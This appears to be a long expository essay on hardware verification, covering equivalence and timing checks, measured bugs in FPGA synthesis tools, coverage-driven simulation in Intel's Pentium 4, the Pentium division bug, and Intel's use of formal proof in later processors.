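Other companies moved from simulation to proof for this kind of comparison. John O'Leary of Intel wrote in *Chips with Confidence* (2016) that checking RTL against schematics, and against other RTL, was widely deployed across the industry. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Case For FPGA Equivalence Checking*, equivalence checking has replaced almost all gate-level simulation for custom chips. It came later to FPGAs, chips whose logic customers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA team can test a new version by loading it onto the chip, but tracking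 down a synthesis error this way can take days.

### Shapes, connections and delays

Layout-versus-schematic comparison and design-rule checking catch different faults. Suppose two wires in the adder from the first section run slightly closer together than the factory allows. Layout-versus-schematic comparison reports a match because the connections are right, but the printed wires may touch. A design-rule checker measures the gap and reports it. Now suppose the two wires are drawn so that they overlap completely at one point. A design-rule checker may find nothing wrong, because the result looks like a single wire of legal width. The comparison with the netlist finds the fault, because the netlist has two wires where the layout has one.

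Both programs depend on files that people write. The design-rule checker applies only the rules in the factory's list, so it accepts any shape that prints badly for a reason those rules don't yet cover. The comparison program needs a file that defines which shapes form a transistor.

Static timing analysis adds up delays. Suppose each AND or OR gate in the adder takes 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), each exclusive-OR takes 30, and each wire takes 10. If the inputs change at time 0, the carry c is ready at 30 and a1 ⊕ b1 at 40. The AND gate that combines them has to wait for the later one, so its output is ready at 70, and the top bit of the sum is ready at 100. That bit reaches the storage cell over another wire at 110. If the cell needs a stable value 15 picoseconds before the clock tick, the shortest workable clock period is 125 picoseconds. A period of 150 leaves 25 picoseconds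 to spare, which engineers call slack. If place and route then makes one wire on this path 40 picoseconds slower, the slack falls to minus 15 and the analysis reports a failure.

The program visits each gate without simulating any particular input, so engineers don't have to guess which additions are slow. But it may report slow paths that no real input would use. Engineers list these paths as exceptions, and a mistaken exception can hide a real failure.

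Intel adopted the method after other manufacturers of the 80286 sped up their versions until they rivalled Intel's own. Intel's engineers had found most of the 286's slow paths only on finished silicon. They ran the chip faster and faster until it failed, then lengthened one clock pulse at a time, such as the 49th in a test program, to see which operation needed longer. For the 386, Intel used a program that searched schematics for slow paths. By the Pentium, long wires added so much delay that Intel also had to replace its simple model of wire delay with one that spread resistance and capacitance along the wire.

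### Measured bugs in the tools that write circuits

Synthesis and layout programs search through huge numbers of possible circuits, and their optimisations make them complicated. A checker's job is simpler because it only has to check the one circuit the search produced. It can also check every design, whereas a company testing its synthesis tool before release can try only a sample.

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, measured how often a synthesis tool's output fails to match the input design. They wrote a program, Verismith, that generates random but valid designs, runs each one through a synthesis tool and uses an equivalence checker to compare the result with the original. When the two differ, Verismith repeatedly removes parts of the design to find a small example that still triggers the fault. The testing took 18,000 hours of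 processor time.

| Tool | Random designs | Wrong netlists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 | 27.1% |
| Yosys, later development version | 51,000 | 7,224 | 14.2% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 | 2.3% |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 | 2.4% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 | 1.1% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 | 0% |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 | 39.5% |

These percentages don't measure how often real designs go wrong, because engineers don't write random code and one bug can cause thousands of test designs to fail. All 17 failures in Quartus Prime Lite came from a single language feature. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 separate bugs: seven that produced wrong circuits, three that crashed a synthesis tool, and one in a simulator they used to confirm failures.

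One of the Yosys bugs shows how small a bug's cause can be. The design multiplied a three-bit number by 6, kept the lowest three bits of the product, and shifted a 1 to the right by that many places. For an input of 4, the product is 24, which is 11000 in binary. Its lowest three bits are 000, so the circuit should have shifted the 1 by 0 places and output 1. The optimised circuit kept the whole product, shifted the 1 by 24 places and output 0.

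Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same designs through four versions of Vivado. Some failures disappeared from one version to the next, but new ones appeared, and 15 designs failed in all four. A tool's good record in one version is therefore weak evidence that the next version is reliable.

Later studies kept finding faults. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added and removed logic that had no effect on a design's output, then looked for synthesised circuits whose behaviour had changed. In five months they reported 15 bugs in Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, and developers confirmed nine as new.

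In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026) tested the next step by giving Vivado's place-and-route software 57,316 random netlists. About 3.3 percent came out with different behaviour. They traced two bugs to optimisations that the software makes to the logic while laying it out. AMD, which makes Vivado, has fixed one. The software was already certified under two safety standards.

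The solver proved only 3,475 of the results equivalent. It ran out of time on most of the others, so the team instead tested 100,000 random inputs per design, which exposed no faults that the solver had missed. The check also compared only logic, so it would not detect if the software had physically connected two signals to the same switch.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Checkers are complicated programs and can have bugs too. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial products that compare a design in C++ with its RTL. They generated small programs with a known constant answer and used each checker to compare them with hardware that output that answer. They found 16 bugs, 12 of which the vendors had confirmed. In nine cases, the checker reported two designs as equivalent when they were not, which could let a faulty design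 through to manufacture. Every bug came from a combination of language features, whereas the vendors' own tests are better at covering features one at a time.

A bug in the checker does little harm if the synthesis tool has worked correctly. A common-mode error is more dangerous because a single mistake affects both the design and its check, so the check passes. Herklotz and Wickerson found that Vivado widened a one-bit constant from 1 to 11 where the language requires 01. A checker that used the same faulty code to read designs would misread the RTL in the same way and report that the netlist matched.

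Their own experiment had this weakness. They used Yosys to prepare designs for the equivalence check, even when they were testing Yosys itself. They acknowledge that the check could therefore miss a bug in the shared code, although it could still catch errors in optimisations that Yosys applied only during full synthesis. To remedy this, they suggested comparing the Yosys netlist with one from another company's tool.

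A checker's independence depends on what it shares with the synthesis software. Intel built its Pentium check partly from its own synthesis software. This posed little risk for the datapath, because people had drawn those circuits and were unlikely to make the same mistakes as the software. The check would have been weaker evidence about control logic that the same software had synthesised. Buying the checker from another company removes shared code, but both companies' engineers may still misread the same sentence in the language standard. AI models that write both a design and its tests raise a similar concern.

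### Answers that a small program can recheck

If a solver finds an input for which the two circuits give different outputs, anyone can confirm the difference by putting that input into both circuits. A claim that no difference exists is harder to confirm, but solvers can support it with a proof certificate, a list of the deductions they made. In the worked example, the certificate would have four lines: a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, contradiction. A separate program can verify each line from the circuit and the lines before it. This program can be much smaller and simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to find the proof.

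Automatic checking makes it possible to use a solver that nobody trusts. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI agent write new SAT solvers for 189 families of problems, for an average of $37 each. They did not review the solvers' code for correctness, because formally verified checkers tested every answer. A general solver that they assembled from more than a hundred of these programs won its track at the 2026 SAT Competition. Checking reduced the specialised solvers' average speedup over the best of four earlier competition winners from 12-fold to fivefold.

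A certificate covers only the conditions given to the solver. If a program mistranslated the RTL into those conditions, the certificate is a valid proof about the wrong circuit. Donaldson gives a similar warning about AI-written proofs, because a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved.

### Correct by construction

Engineers can try to build a tool that cannot produce a wrong result, instead of checking every result. Researchers have written synthesis programs with mathematical proofs that the output always matches the input. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest doing the same for place and route. Commercial tools do not come with such proofs. Herklotz and Wickerson point out that even the designers of Silver, a formally verified processor, had to assume that the tools turning it into hardware had no bugs.

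For part of the 486, Intel relied on a method of construction meant to make the layout correct. It had checked the connections on the 386 with a program that extracted the circuit from the finished layout. For the 486 it wrote ChPPR, a tool that arranged large blocks of the chip so that they touched edge to edge. Each block had to leave half of every required spacing clear at its boundary. If the factory required one micrometre between wires, for example, each block left half a micrometre clear, so any two neighbours had a legal gap between them.

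ChPPR confirmed that the blocks met and were connected correctly, without extracting the layout. This was orders of magnitude faster than the usual check, and Intel used the tool on its main processors until about 2005. Gelsinger and colleagues don't say whether any errors got through, but such long use suggests that few serious ones did. Intel still had a check, but it was much smaller and was sufficient only as long as every block obeyed the boundary rule.

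## Simulation, coverage and the work that stayed with people

Equivalence, layout and timing checks all take the RTL as given. Functional verification checks whether the RTL does what was intended, and engineers do most of it by simulation. A program calculates how the circuit would respond to some inputs, one clock cycle at a time, for comparison with the response the team expected. Computers do nearly all of the running and comparing, but people still decide what to expect, which situations matter and what a failure means.

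### Testing a queue with sixteen places

Suppose a queue circuit must store up to 16 numbers and return them in the order they arrived. Engineers begin with a verification plan, which lists the features and situations they intend to test. While writing it, they notice that the one-sentence specification doesn't cover the arrival of a seventeenth number. The queue could refuse the new number or drop the oldest one. Someone has to ask the architect, who decides that the queue should refuse the new number.

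A verification engineer then writes a reference model, a separate program that produces the right answers. For the queue, this can be an ordinary list that ignores new numbers once it has 16 entries. The engineer also sets up constrained random tests, in which software picks inputs at random within limits that people choose. For example, each cycle might either write a number or read one, with reads three times as likely. The simulator gives the same inputs to the RTL and the reference model and reports any difference in their outputs.

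Engineers add assertions, rules that must hold in every cycle, such as "the queue never holds more than 16 numbers." An assertion fails in the cycle where something goes wrong, whereas comparing outputs might not reveal the error until much later, when another circuit tries to read a number the queue has lost.

Coverage is the share of the listed situations that the tests have reached. With three reads for every write, the queue is usually almost empty and is full in only about one cycle in 65 million. A million cycles of passing tests would therefore probably leave "queue full" at zero in the coverage report. The engineer sees the gap and reverses the ratio, so the queue is full about two-thirds of the time. The new tests soon show that the RTL overwrites the oldest number.

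Software can also measure code coverage, without any plan, by recording which lines of the RTL the tests have executed. But code coverage can reach 100 percent even if the designer forgot to write any logic for a full queue, because it counts only the lines that exist. The gap appears in a report only if somebody thought of a full queue and listed it in the plan.

| Step | What people do | What software does |
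|---|---|---|
| Verification plan | Read the specification, question the architects and list what to test | Tracks which entries have passing tests |
| Reference model | Write one or choose an existing one | Runs it alongside the RTL and compares the results |
| Constrained random tests | Set the limits and probabilities | Generates and runs the tests |
| Assertions | State the rules | Checks the rules in every cycle |
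| Coverage | List the situations that matter | Counts the situations reached, and measures code coverage unaided |
| Gaps in coverage | Work out why the tests miss a situation, then redirect them | Reports the gaps |
| Failures | Decide whether the design, the test or the specification is wrong | Saves the failing test so that engineers can replay it |

Full processors need the same ingredients. *Verification Overview* describes the tests for Ibex, a small open-source processor. One program generates random software for the processor to run, while the test setup adds random memory delays, memory errors and interrupts. The results are compared with those from Spike, an existing reference model. According to lowRISC's *Ibex inside*, the coverage plan includes every instruction and every combination of instruction type and pipeline stall, a pause in the processor's internal assembly line. Even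 this small processor has too many optional settings for its developers to verify every combination, so they concentrate on a few.

Bennett and Eder (2025) write in *Review of Machine Learning for Micro-Electronic Design Verification* that a typical project may have hundreds of coverage models, each a list of situations for tests to reach, and that an industrial test generator can have over 1,000 constraints. The last 10 percent of the situations are often the hardest to reach because they are rare.

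### How Intel tested the Pentium 4

Intel's Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL. Bentley (2001) describes in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* how the company looked for bugs before tapeout. The verification team began with 10 people who had worked on the previous design, the Pentium Pro. Intel hired about 40 more in 1997 and another 20 in 1998, most of them new graduates. At one stage recruiting took a quarter of the team's effort, and the original members then had to train the new hires.

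Intel divided the processor into six clusters and built a test environment for each, with code that imitated the neighbouring clusters. This gave engineers more control, because the Pentium 4 broke instructions into smaller operations and reordered them, which made it difficult to write a program for the whole chip that would cause a particular event deep inside it. Bentley compares this to "pushing on a piece of string." Engineers could also test each cluster during the more than six months it took to get the whole chip working in simulation. But the test environments were a lot of work to maintain and had many bugs of their own, which Intel left out of its bug total.

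By tapeout, Intel had recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the design:

| How Intel found them | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| People reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |

Engineers no longer read most gates and wires, but they still read RTL, and reading it uncovered one bug in five. Bentley calls it "a highly effective technique," as it had been on earlier projects. A reader can spot a faulty line before any test reaches it, and may know something about a neighbouring unit that the line's author didn't. Bentley doesn't report the hours spent on reading or simulation, so we can't tell which found more bugs per hour. Formal verification found few bugs, but Intel thought its other checks would have missed some of them.

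Sometimes the team could check behaviour without predicting the right answer. To save power, the Pentium 4 stopped the clock in idle parts of the chip under about 350 conditions. Stopping the clock was not supposed to change what the chip did in any cycle, so engineers ran the same tests with the feature on and off and had software compare the results. They still needed a list of the planned conditions to check that each one saved power as intended. A dedicated team of up to five people found more than 200 bugs, and the feature worked on the first silicon.

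### Four minutes of running time

Intel ran its simulations on a pool of computers that grew to several thousand, and kept them busy more than 90 percent of the time. By tapeout they had simulated 238.4 billion clock cycles. A processor running at 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second, would get through that many in about four minutes. (Bentley's paper gives two minutes.) A computer with a Pentium III processor could simulate only three to five cycles of the whole chip per second.

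Simulation on this scale can only sample what a processor does, so the team had to choose carefully what to simulate in its four minutes. If Intel had spent all its cycles on a single 32-bit adder and never repeated a pair of inputs, it would have tried about one pair in 77 million. A processor is much harder to cover than an adder, because its response also depends on what it has stored from earlier inputs.

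Faster machines have since let engineers test a larger sample of a design's possible behaviour. The *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020) reports that simulation can no longer keep up with large designs that include processors and software. Many teams therefore also use emulators, special-purpose machines that run a design much faster than simulation on an ordinary computer, or load the design onto FPGAs. These methods let engineers run real software before tapeout, but they still test only some of the possible behaviour.

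### What caused the bugs

Intel also studied how the bugs had got into the design. The main causes were:

| Cause | Share of bugs analysed |
|---|---|
| Slips, such as typing errors, careless copying and leaving mistakes for the tests to find | 12.7% |
| Miscommunication among architects, designers and microcode writers | 11.4% |
| Problems in the definition of the chip's internal organisation | 9.3% |
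| Changes whose effects elsewhere the designer overlooked | 9.3% |
| Special cases that the designer implemented wrongly | 8.0% |
| Power-saving logic | 5.7% |
| Poor documentation | 4.4% |

Features defined late in the project caused 2.8 percent of the bugs, and designers misunderstanding what they were supposed to build caused 2.6 percent. Together with miscommunication and poor documentation, these account for about a fifth of the bugs. In such cases the designer may have written exactly what they meant, and a synthesis tool would have accurately turned it into gates.

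Another 2.8 percent came from assertions that were wrong, too strict or out of date after a design change. Checks can contain mistakes too, so when one fails, a person has to work out whether the design or the check is at fault. Some designers in the category of slips had been less careful because they were counting on the tests.

### How coverage can mislead

The team tracked almost 2.5 million conditions within units of the Pentium 4 and more than 250,000 between units, where one designer's assumptions meet another's. By tapeout, tests had reached almost 90 percent of the conditions within units but only 75 percent of those between them. Roughly 250,000 conditions within units and more than 60,000 between units had therefore never occurred in a test.

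Intel also found a large, unexpected gap in its testing of the Pentium 4. The processor's complex instructions ran small internal programs called microcode. Engineers had written more than 12,000 new tests meant to explore the processor's architecture fully, but when they measured coverage, they found that the whole set had exercised less than 10 percent of the microcode paths.

The test writers had caused the gap by trying to save time. Events such as page faults, in which a program needs data that is not in main memory, take many cycles to handle, and the simulator ran at about three cycles a second. The writers had therefore set up memory so that these events wouldn't happen, which left the microcode for handling them almost untested. The team changed its tests and tools to reach the missing paths and found several bugs there.

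The number of tests had been a poor guide to their quality before. Earlier Intel projects had relied on inherited tests with little documentation and unknown coverage. The Pentium 4 team ran these old tests as a late cross-check, after fixing the bugs that its new tests had found, and they exposed nothing significant.

Intel used low coverage to decide where to look, but high coverage is weaker evidence that a design is correct. Code coverage counts a line as covered once a test executes it, even if nobody checked the result. Functional coverage is measured against a list of situations that people write, and they may leave some out. Bennett and Eder conclude that even full coverage of both kinds does not guarantee a design without bugs.

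*Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) tested how much coverage helps find bugs. The researchers studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and inserted similar ones into three designs. They then ran fuzzers, programs that test a processor with large amounts of random software. Two of the fuzzers use coverage to choose what to try next. According to the project page, both found the same bugs, about 42 percent of the total, with or without this feedback. A third fuzzer, which ignores coverage, found 40 percent and was much faster.

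The researchers suspect that coverage figures give little guidance in hardware because so many things happen at once that almost any input raises them. They don't conclude that coverage is useless in general. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) offers some support for coverage as one aid among several. In a test on 90 processor bugs, coverage guidance alone found 5.6 percent of them, knowledge of past bugs alone found 38.9 percent, and the two together found 61.1 percent. These experiments mostly concern coverage that software derives from the design, so they are less informative about lists that engineers write from a specification.

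### Where the engineers' time goes

Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has surveyed the industry with Wilson Research Group since 2007. In the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which had 604 participants, verification took up roughly half of project time. *Part 8* of the company's 2018 results gave an average of 53 percent, with no significant change since 2012 even though designs had grown. Bennett and Eder cite a figure of up to 70 percent.

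Staffing changed more than the time share did. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of verification engineers on an average project grew by 12.6 percent a year, more than doubling, while the number of designers grew by 3.8 percent a year. By 2018 demand for verification engineers had levelled off, and the average project had slightly more of them than designers. The 2022 edition of Siemens' *Part 8* again found about one verification engineer per designer, although five per designer was not unusual for processors. SemiWiki gives the average peak in 2022 as about 12 of each. Working back from the survey's growth rates gives about five verification engineers and eight designers on a typical project in 2007.

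Designers also spend about half their time on verification (53 percent in 2014, 46 percent in 2018 and 49 percent in 2022). With equal numbers of designers and verification engineers, and assuming that verification engineers do nothing else, roughly three-quarters of their combined hours go to verification. Debugging takes more of verification engineers' time than any other task, and its share rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2018. Simulators produce failures automatically, but engineers still have to trace many of them to their causes.

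Through 2022, Siemens recruited survey participants from industry lists, including the membership of its own Verification Academy. Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies participants and screens them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution in comparing exact values across the change. The time share was about half in both 2018 and 2026, which therefore shows only that it probably did not change dramatically.

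The surveys also began long after logic synthesis had spread, so they can't show how it affected staffing. Intel's bug counts go back further. *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (Schubert, 2003) reports that 800 logic bugs were found before first silicon in the Pentium, 2,240 in the Pentium Pro and 7,855 in the Pentium 4. Intel projected 25,000 for the next generation. From the Pentium to the Pentium 4, transistors increased about 13-fold and bugs found increased about tenfold. Some of the increase in bugs may reflect a more thorough search. Still, automation had let Intel build much larger designs, and people had to verify the additional behaviour.

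### Why verification planning resisted automation

People planning verification usually lack the complete description that a synthesis tool works from. Bennett and Eder report that specifications are often incomplete, and that some engineers regard them as more "a statement of intent" than a rigorous reference. Software could not have found the answer to the question about the seventeenth number in the queue, because there was no answer until the architect gave one.

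On a large chip, no single person knows everything the design is supposed to do. Blackmore (2020) describes one overall verification plan at the chipmaker Infineon and more than 100 detailed verification specifications, which require expertise in each area. The *Verification Methodology Manual for SystemVerilog* recommends that experienced design, verification and software engineers all review the requirements, including people from outside the project. Schubert describes a Pentium 4 bug in which parts of the chip could wait for each other forever. The bug took 21 clock cycles to unfold and came from logic that several designers had written. Each had concentrated on their own area, and nobody could realistically have considered every such sequence of events.

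Companies also use this division of knowledge as a safeguard. One engineer turns the specification into RTL while another turns it into tests, and a mismatch between the RTL and the tests can expose a misreading. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Simulation-Based Approach* presents verification as a second path from the specification that guards against misinterpretation. This method still misses common-mode errors, such as the shared misreading of the two-bit adder's specification.

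Intentions change during a project too. Pentium 4 engineers introduced bugs when they changed the design to fix other bugs or meet timing, and when they squeezed late features into working logic. Each change can make a test, an assertion or part of the plan obsolete. Foster found that verification engineers and project managers commonly complained about changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications, although design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws.

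Directing tests at known gaps looks easier to automate, because the targets are already listed. *Coverage directed test generation for functional verification using Bayesian networks* describes an early attempt at IBM to learn which settings of a test generator would reach which situations. A later IBM paper, *Automatic boosting of cross product coverage using Bayesian networks*, observed that engineers with deep knowledge of the design typically still wrote the directions for the test generator by hand, and that the learning systems needed manual work from a machine-learning specialist.

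Bennett and Eder trace research on machine learning for verification back to 1997 and find that most of it has tried to raise coverage. In 2025 the industry still relied heavily on random simulation directed by experts. Bennett and Eder attribute the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of comparing methods, choosing suitable uses and finding people with the right skills. Better tools could remove these practical obstacles without making the specification any more complete. AI is already common in some verification tasks, including test writing. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using it beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent said it was broadly integrated across their verification work.

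## What formal proof took over after the Pentium division bug

Formal verification, which checks a design by mathematical proof, can cover every pair of numbers that a processor might have to divide, which are too many to try in simulation. Intel was helping to fund university research on formal verification by 1990, but O'Leary dates the company's own research group to early 1995, shortly after a division error in the Pentium became front-page news.

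### Sixteen missing entries

In long division, a person estimates how many times the divisor goes into the remainder, subtracts that multiple and repeats. The 486 did this in binary and got one bit of the answer per step. The Pentium worked in base 4 and got two. Its method, known as SRT, uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so if one digit is slightly too large, a negative digit can follow and compensate. Because an approximate digit is good enough, the chip could look it up in a table, using only the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. It then calculated

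new remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that the Pentium's division method works only while the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. The remaining digits can contribute at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 times the divisor, so they cannot make up for a remainder outside that range.

The Pentium's division table had 2,048 entries, and Intel said a faulty script had left out five of them. Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, which held 0 instead of 2, though only five of them could cause an error. He doubts Intel's explanation because the gaps follow a boundary line that is 1/8 too low, which points to a mistake in the mathematics rather than in copying the table.

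Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 reaches one of the five entries. The chip first scales the numbers by powers of 2, to about 1.0004 and 1.5, so the remainder must stay between −4 and 4. Edelman's description of the algorithm leads to these steps:

| Step | Remainder | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
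| 7 | −0.5036 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.9857 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | **0 instead of 2** |

With the right digit, the next remainder would have been 4 × (3.9427 − 3), or about 3.77. With the digit 0, it is about 15.77. The chip can represent remainders only from −8 to just under 8, so 15.77 wraps round to −0.23, and the calculation loses 16. This accounts for the whole error in the answer, which is 1.333739069 instead of 1.333820449. Multiplying the wrong answer by the divisor and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 leaves 256 instead of 0.

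The error occurs in only about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers. Edelman proves that a calculation can reach a bad table entry only from the entry just below it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row in particular places. He also quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt on why testing could miss the bad entries. Engineers who wrongly believe that a table entry is unreachable can leave it out and, for the same reason, not write a test for it.

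### How a mathematician found the error

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. He calculated each sum by two methods and used several computers. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recounts that one of his totals disagreed with a published value in June 1994. He spent the summer looking for mistakes in his 3,000 lines of code and found a real bug in his compiler, which he blamed for a while.

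In October a Pentium and a 486 gave different sums, and Nicely traced the difference to 1/824,633,702,441. He got the same wrong answer in another programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on a Pentium with a different motherboard. The error disappeared when he switched off the chip's floating-point unit, the part that calculates with fractions. Finally he tried a display model in an office-supply shop, and it also gave the wrong answer.

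Intel's technical support had no explanation after six days, so on 30 October Nicely described the bug in an email to about a dozen people, and the news spread online. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out the Pentium's division method from a list of its wrong answers and predicted that its result for 4,195,835/3,145,727 would be especially inaccurate. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to check, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*.

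Intel's own tests had already revealed the error by the early summer of 1994, and the company had quietly corrected the design. MathWorks' *The Pentium Papers* (2016) says Intel first responded by faxing a prepared statement to people who contacted technical support. Intel would replace a chip only if the customer could show a need for the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days for someone who ran calculations for 15 minutes a day. It stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. Intel's estimate implies roughly 900 random divisions a day, while IBM assumed 4.2 million, on numbers about 90 times as likely to trigger the error as random ones.

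Shirriff and Nicely largely agree with Intel about the risk to ordinary users. But anyone with a Pentium could type in Coe's numbers and see the wrong answer. On 20 December Intel (1994) announced that it would replace the chip for any owner who asked, and apologised for a policy that had "seemed arrogant and uncaring" to some people. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* puts the cost of replacing and writing off the processors at $475 million before tax. O'Leary cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar error at $12 billion, because Intel was selling many more chips by then.

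### Two ways to prove that a queue never overflows

The sixteen-place queue from the previous section should never hold more than 16 numbers. Engineers can prove this with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, describe the approach, which they originated in 1981. For the queue it works like this:

1. Start with an empty queue, which has a count of 0.
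2. Find every state that could follow one clock cycle later. A write makes the count 1, and a read leaves it at 0.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Check that every state obeys the rule.

If the design is correct, the search ends after finding the 17 counts from 0 to 16, which proves the rule for every sequence of reads and writes, however long. If the queue wrongly accepts another number when full, the search reaches a count of 17 and the program reports a sequence that leads there, such as 17 writes in a row.

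Model checking becomes difficult because every additional storage cell can double the number of states, which researchers call the state explosion problem. The queue's count of its entries needs only five cells, but the sixteen 32-bit numbers it can hold need another 512. Those 512 cells have 2⁵¹² possible patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A model checker can leave out cells that don't affect the rule it is checking, so it can ignore the numbers when the rule is only about the count. But it has to include them to prove that they come out unchanged and in order.

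Schubert reports that the model checker Intel used for most of the Pentium 4's control logic could handle only a few hundred inputs and storage elements at a time. Engineers had to break larger properties into smaller ones, including hundreds for one proof about the order in which the processor ran its operations.

Theorem proving avoids listing states. A person supplies an argument, often with help from software, and a program checks each step. For the queue, the argument can be:

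1. An empty queue obeys the rule.
2. A queue with 16 numbers refuses any more, so it cannot grow.
3. A queue with 15 or fewer has at most 16 after one write.
4. So if the queue obeys the rule in one cycle, it obeys it in the next, and therefore always.

The same argument works for a queue with a million places if the numbers are changed. But somebody has to find the argument, and this can be much harder for a real circuit.

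SRT division has a similar proof. If the remainder is at most 8/3 of the divisor in size, subtracting the divisor times at least one of the five possible digits brings it to at most 2/3, and multiplying by 4 brings it back to at most 8/3. This argument fails at the faulty Pentium's five bad entries. Edelman describes a program by Randal Bryant that uses decision diagrams to check a division table this way. But such a program needs correct information about which entries are unreachable, or it may reject a good table.

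Intel combined automatic checking with theorem proving. Its tools simulated circuits using symbols in place of 0s and 1s. If the inputs to a one-bit adder are p and q, for example, the simulator returns p ∧ q for the carry and p ⊕ q for the sum, which covers all four cases in one run. A multiplier is too complicated to check this way all at once, so engineers split the proof into steps like those of written multiplication. They used simulation to check that the circuit produced each row correctly, then that it added the rows and rounded the sum correctly. A theorem prover confirmed that these facts about bits together meant the circuit multiplied two numbers and rounded the result.

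### Ten thousand proofs for the Pentium 4

Intel first verified floating-point circuits formally on the Pentium Pro, as a research project. The Pentium 4 was the first Intel processor to use formal verification on a large scale during design. According to Bentley, the team concentrated on arithmetic and instruction decoding because bugs in both had reached customers before. By tapeout, the team was maintaining more than 10,000 proofs and had found over 100 bugs. It believed that about 20 of these would have been missed by every other check before manufacture. Schubert counts differently and gives some 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs.

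One of these bugs was in multiplication. An exact product usually has more bits than the chip can store, so the chip drops the lowest ones. In "round up" mode it must increase a positive result slightly if any dropped bit is 1, and it keeps a "sticky bit" to record whether one is. The Pentium 4 design could set the sticky bit wrongly for numbers of the form

a = X·2^(i+15) + 2^i and b = Y·2^(j+15) + 2^j, where i + j = 54

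and X and Y are any whole numbers that fit. Multiplying them gives

ab = (XY·2¹⁵ + X + Y)·2⁶⁹ + 2⁵⁴

The lowest 69 bits of the product therefore contain a single 1. If the chip drops those bits without detecting the 1, it fails to round up.

Bentley estimates that random inputs would trigger this bug about once in 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications. Late in the project, Intel was simulating 5 to 6 billion clock cycles a week. Even if every cycle had tested a new pair of numbers, finding the bug would have taken about 1.6 billion years on average. A finished chip testing a billion pairs a second would still have needed about 16,000 years. By contrast, a chip doing a million random divisions a second would hit the original Pentium bug in about two and a half hours.

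An error this rare would probably never have affected anyone's work. But Bentley thought it could have led to another recall, because a customer who learned which numbers triggered it could have reproduced it at will.

### Where proof replaced most of the testing

On the Pentium 4, formal verification supplemented simulation but did not replace it. For the Core i7, Intel went further in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations and works out memory addresses. The cluster implements more than 2,700 internal operations, some with two 80-bit inputs, which allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations.

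*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how an Intel team made proof its main method and stopped developing random tests to meet coverage targets. The team still used simulation to check that early versions basically worked, and occasionally as a backup when proofs were late. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. This was similar to a normal testing team for a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger.

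Three bugs reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster in the processor, and Intel fixed them before mass production. The proofs missed two more bugs that simulation of the whole chip caught:

| Bug | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A false signal when storing certain data | Silicon | The formal specification didn't say what should happen |
| Two programs running at once could overwrite each other's mode setting | Silicon | The team hadn't finished the proof before tapeout |
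| The wrong type of memory-protection error | Silicon | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with a neighbouring cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| A false warning that a result was inexact | Whole-chip simulation | The design and specification both reused old material and missed the same planned change |
| Reading some stored constants corrupted a later comparison | Whole-chip simulation | The team hadn't done the proof yet |

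Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the misses to incorrect specifications and two to late work. None came from a false proof. The fourth bug was a common-mode error.

The team could take on a whole cluster partly because earlier projects had produced reusable proofs and tested methods for particular kinds of circuit. Symbolic simulation handled most operations directly. For the control logic, people had to find rules that always held, as in the queue example, but this time they needed about 800. Many of these rules concerned power-saving logic like the Pentium 4's.

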